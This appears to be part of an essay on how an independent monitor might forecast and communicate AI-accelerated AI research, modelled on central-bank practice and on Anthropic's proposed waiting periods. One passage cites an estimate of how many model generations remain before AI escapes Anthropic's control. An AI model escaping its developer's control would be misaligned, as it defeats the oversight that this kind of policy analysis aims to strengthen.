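If we add a 10% chance that growth stops for good before AI automates coding, the most likely date stays the same and the median becomes later by little more than a month. The mean date no longer exists, because we can't average a date with "never", so a monitor should not lead with a mean date.

### One estimate in four forms

A fan chart would show uplift at about 2 now and about 6 in a year, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 20 for the later figure. The British experiment by McMahon and colleagues suggests that the bands would slightly reduce the monitor's influence at first but protect it after the worst kind of miss. Large misses are likely with AI, so the protection is worth having. On an ordinary scale, though, the fan would sweep upwards both because the median grows faster and faster and because the uncertainty widens, and readers could easily confuse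 the two. If the vertical axis showed doublings of the gain, the median would become a straight line and only the widening would remain, but the public may find that axis harder to read.

Bernanke's complaint about the Bank of England's fans applies more strongly here, because a new monitor has no past errors to base the widths on and has to make them up. In this example, at least, the widths follow from two published ranges. The widths may still be wrong, but a critic who thinks 1.33 to 4 is too narrow can substitute another range and redraw the fan.

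Suppose a dot plot shows the estimates of five forecasters, each using the inputs from one of the first five rows of the earlier table. Their dots fall at 13, 15, 21, 33 and 34 months, with a median of 21. The forecasters at 33 and 34 months have similar dates for different reasons. One thinks AI hardly helps programmers yet, and the other thinks the gain is growing slowly. If a good trial showed that uplift is 2 today, the first should move their date about a year earlier and the second should leave theirs unchanged. The Federal Reserve's dot plot does not show such differences, but an AI panel could show them by printing each person's inputs beside the dot.

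The experiments are strong evidence against using plain dots, because members of the public saw as little uncertainty in them as in single numbers. Each dot would need a bar showing that panelist's 80% range. The panel should probably also name its members, so that readers can score their forecasts and notice when they change their minds. Federal Reserve officials seem to have been only weakly bound by their dots, so any fear among officials that names would make people cling to their forecasts may be overstated. Most AI forecasters already publish under their own names. The panel might let employees of AI companies stay anonymous if they would answer more frankly that way.

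Scenarios suit conditions that somebody could choose to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a change, a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

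The worked example gives an upper limit on how much such waits could delay full automation. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted. If every generation takes that long and all progress stops during the wait, a 14-day wait makes each generation 18% longer, and full automation comes after 25 months instead of 21. Waits of 60 and 90 days give 38 and 46 months. The real delays would be shorter, because a company could continue its research with the older model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also made the generous assumption that all progress stops during the wait. He supposed that AI was six generations from escaping Anthropic's control, and found that 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

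Charles Goodhart objected that the choice among the Bank of England's scenarios is arbitrary, and David Aikman doubted that anyone could check them afterwards. A scenario about a waiting period is easier to check than one about an energy shock, because a legislature either passes the law or doesn't, and the monitor can then score the scenario whose condition came true. But if the monitor publishes only scenarios in which somebody slows AI down, people will assume it wants a slowdown. It should include at least one in which progress speeds up, for example because companies get more computing power than expected.

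The remaining form is a statement of what would change the estimate. If the gain doubles every five months, uplift should rise from 2 to about 2.5 over the next quarter, so a reading of 2.5 would be no news at all. Other readings would move the date:

| Next quarter's measurement | Change in the date at face value | Change with half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 months later | 1.5 months later |
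| 2.5 | None | None |
| 4.0 | 5 months earlier | 2.5 months earlier |

Giving the new measurement half the weight is right if it is as reliable as the old estimate and their errors are independent. The monitor reveals its reaction function, or how it responds to new data, by publishing the table, as Anna Paulson wanted the Federal Reserve to do with its own reaction function.

Most people won't study such a table, and in 2013 the press reported the Bank of England's condition as if it were a date. But the monitor can summarize the table in a plain sentence, such as "Uplift rose from 2 to 2.5, as we expected, so our forecast has not changed." In Kryvtsov and Petersen's laboratory, telling people simply what had just happened steadied their forecasts more than giving them a forecast or a commitment did.

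The public is most likely to see a sentence copied from the release, since newspapers rarely print the charts. The range and the condition should therefore be in the opening sentences:

> AI makes coding at the leading company about twice as fast (probably between 1.3 and 4 times). If nobody slows AI development, we see a 10% chance that AI takes over coding there within a year and a 60% chance within two. If the speedup is about 2.5 times next quarter, we will not change this forecast.

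The fan chart and the panel can follow for readers who want them. A scenario is worth adding when somebody is seriously considering the policy it describes.

### Headline, condition and calendar

The sample text names no year. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, explains why that matters, using one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of the milestone arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The essay argues that academics may hope people take a named year as the median, but most take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

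Forethought also divides the same forecast by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A minister can plan with these figures, whereas a median of 2030 suggests that nothing needs to be ready before then. A monitor should lead with probabilities for the periods in which its readers make decisions. It can give the median estimate of current uplift, with its range, and put the median date further down.

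The monitor can assume that nobody slows AI down, or it can try to account for new laws and pauses. The AI Futures Project chose the first because it thought that guessing at slowdowns would make its forecast less informative. The Bank of England had trouble with projections it did not believe, which suggests that the monitor should also publish the chance that its assumption holds. If the monitor sees a 30% chance that somebody imposes an effective limit, the chance of full automation within two years falls from 62% to about 43%, plus the chance that a limit is imposed and full automation happens anyway.

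The release also has to list the models it covers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the count included more of its recent internal models. A company could change its apparent speed by choosing which models to show the monitor.

"Within two years" is a rolling horizon, so its end date moves with each release and can hide a delay. Suppose uplift is still 2 next quarter and the monitor accepts the reading as accurate. The new release will again give a 10% chance of full automation within a year and 62% within two, even though the median date has slipped from May to August 2028. A fixed date makes the delay obvious, because the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 falls from about 76% to 66%. The monitor could put the rolling probabilities first and print the fixed-date probabilities next to those from the previous release.

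A quarterly schedule is probably about right. The gain should grow more than fivefold in a year, so annual releases would leave readers with very old figures, while monthly releases would contain mostly noise. Even over a quarter, the expected growth is 0.6 of a doubling, half the monitor's typical error in estimating the current gain. The monitor can measure the change more accurately by repeating the same measurement each time, because errors common to both readings cancel in the comparison. When it changes its method, it should recalculate the old figures and separate the effect of the new method from the effect of new data. Between releases it should correct mistakes and publish nothing else, since people seem to accept changes more easily when they arrive on schedule.

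### When the test is too easy

Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Suppose a model passes all 20 of a monitor's hardest tasks. The monitor can't tell whether the model almost never fails at such tasks or fails about one time in seven, since a model with a 14% failure rate would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. If the monitor keeps publishing a central estimate, its line will flatten because the test has no harder tasks, and readers will see a slowdown that may not exist.

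The chart's central line should end where the test stops giving reliable measurements, and an arrow marked "at least" should continue from there. METR came close to this in May when it declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The monitor should set the stopping rule in advance, such as ending the line once a model fails fewer than ten tasks, so that nobody can accuse it of dropping an inconvenient number.

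Uplift trials have a different kind of ceiling. They need people who will work without AI for comparison, and METR found that those who expected the most help from AI were less willing to take part. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to take part. Results from the remaining volunteers can still give a lower limit on uplift, and the monitor should present them that way.

### Scoring past estimates

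A monitor could pass a test of how often outcomes land in its ranges simply by publishing very wide ones. Statisticians use a score that also penalizes width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower is better. Moving the upper end out by a small step adds one step to the score through the extra width, and subtracts ten steps whenever the outcome lands above the range. The expected score is therefore lowest when the chance of landing above is one in ten, so the monitor gets its best expected score by publishing the range it believes.

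The fan's range for next year, from 2.5 to 20, is 3.7 wide when measured in doublings of the gain. A bolder monitor might publish a range of 4 to 9, which is 1.4 wide. If uplift turns out to be 6, the bolder monitor has the better (lower) score, 1.4 against 3.7. If uplift is 20, which is outside the narrower range, the bolder monitor scores 13.9 and the cautious one still scores 3.7. Both should compare their scores with those of a simple forecast that extends last year's trend, since a monitor that can't beat that forecast adds little.

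The estimate for the present needs scoring too. This is easier for AI researchers than for central bankers, because researchers can test old models again. METR has already compared people using an older and a newer model on the same research task. If companies keep old models available, a monitor could later retest the models from August 2026 with a better method and check whether uplift was really 2, although people will be more skilled at using AI by then.

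It will take years to tell whether a monitor's ranges are reliable. Suppose its 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time. A well-calibrated monitor would have only a 3% chance of 12 or fewer hits in 20 separate quarterly outcomes, so a result that poor would be good evidence of overconfidence. But the overconfident monitor has only a 58% chance of doing that badly. Twenty quarters is five years, and the worked example gives an 89% chance that AI will automate coding within three, so coding may be automated before anyone knows whether the ranges were reliable.

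### Where the comparison with central banks fails

The Federal Reserve knows today's interest rate exactly, and the dots in its dot plot cover only future rates. Anyone monitoring AI acceleration has to estimate today's uplift as well as next year's, and readers may not realise that today's figure is also an estimate.

Economists can also tell how much news a projection contains by comparing it with market prices or regular surveys of traders. AI uplift isn't traded on any market. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but one person's expectation is a poor substitute for a market's. Anthropic's share price doesn't help much either. The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day the company announced its waiting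 period and a delay to its next model, but buyers may have welcomed the delay, ignored it, or been reacting to something else. To measure surprises, a monitor should ask a fixed group of forecasters for their expectations a week before each release.

The units are a deeper problem. People argue about how to measure inflation, but they agree that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 4% to 6%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. If ability is measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but if it is measured in doublings, the increase was only 1.3 doublings.

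Indices built from many benchmarks have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical curve to convert test scores into points, and a different curve could fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. Lewis found that benchmarks published since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The same real improvement could therefore raise the index faster, which may explain some of the acceleration people saw in 2024.

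METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast relies on Anthropic's version of that index, so it may have the same flaw. METR got a lower factor when it included other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models are. But the argument that the speed-up is real doesn't depend only on the index. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and considers the central finding significant despite its limits.

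Uplift has better units, because an hour saved is an hour saved. The trouble is deciding which work to count. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, an uplift of 20 in coding speeds up the whole job by only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/20} \approx 1.9$$

Readers of Kwa's calculation about Anthropic's researchers disagreed about this kind of bottleneck. A monitor should name the work in every sentence that contains the number, even if that means some repetition.

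A central bank's projections come from the people who will set the interest rate, but nobody has that kind of control over the pace of AI. Several companies and governments could respond to a high estimate, and each will partly wait to see what the others do. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. For now, the companies' own policies therefore contain some of the clearest statements of what would follow from faster progress.

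### Keeping the estimate apart from a pledge

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is a factor of two. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 policy, the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such progress. Because a forecast alone can be enough, it matters even more who makes it.

When Anthropic reported on the factor in August, it had both made the estimate and set the threshold, so it had to decide whether a figure very close to two was above or below it. A better arrangement would have the monitor publish the probability that the factor exceeds two, and the company announce in advance the probability at which it will act.

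Simple arithmetic can guide the company's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, $C$ the cost of acting when it has not, and $L$ the loss from failing to act when it has. Acting is better when $pL > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If failing to act would be four times as bad as acting needlessly, the company should act once the probability passes 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait for 50%. METR's November figures imply a probability of about 40%, so a company with a 20% cut-off would already have acted and one with a 50% cut-off would not, even if they accepted the same estimate and disagreed only about how bad each mistake would be. The pledge should also specify whether the first published figure or a later revision counts, because otherwise any change of method will start an argument.

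The monitor needs some independence for this to work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny notes that the company provided free use of its models for the assessment. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, particularly for people who want slower progress, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for the conclusion. An agreement could let the monitor publish the probability that the threshold has been crossed, whatever else the company removes.

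### Who could be held to Amodei's proposals?

Amodei's statements became more specific this autumn, much as the Federal Reserve's guidance did after 2008. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The statement gave no speed, date or condition, so no company could clearly break it. His November essay proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

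The 60-to-90-day wait is part of that proposal and binds nobody unless a legislature passes it. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait as the evidence changed. The agency would also have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase that leaves as much room for judgement as Kevin Warsh's "sufficient speed".

Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to an Odyssean promise. The company will not use a new frontier model to improve future models for two weeks after training it, even if competitors do. But Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so the company can presumably end it. The short wait is believable partly because it delays the company so little. A 90-day wait could have much more effect, but the company would have a strong reason to break it if a rival pulled ahead. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors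 will too. He argues that a company whose work could destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

Anthropic has also attached a condition to a date. It moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied. If training starts in January, outsiders will learn that the company considered its progress good enough, but not what standard it applied. If it starts in March, some people will probably report a missed deadline, even though the condition allows for a delay.

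Courts could hold companies to some of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability applies after someone has been harmed, and a company that breaks a waiting period might not harm anyone for years.

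Until there is a law, enforcement depends mostly on people who can see inside the company. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic finishes training a model, so they can't tell when the 14 days begin. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check. If they are allowed to publish when each wait started and when Anthropic first used the model for research, anyone can work out whether the company waited the full 14 days.
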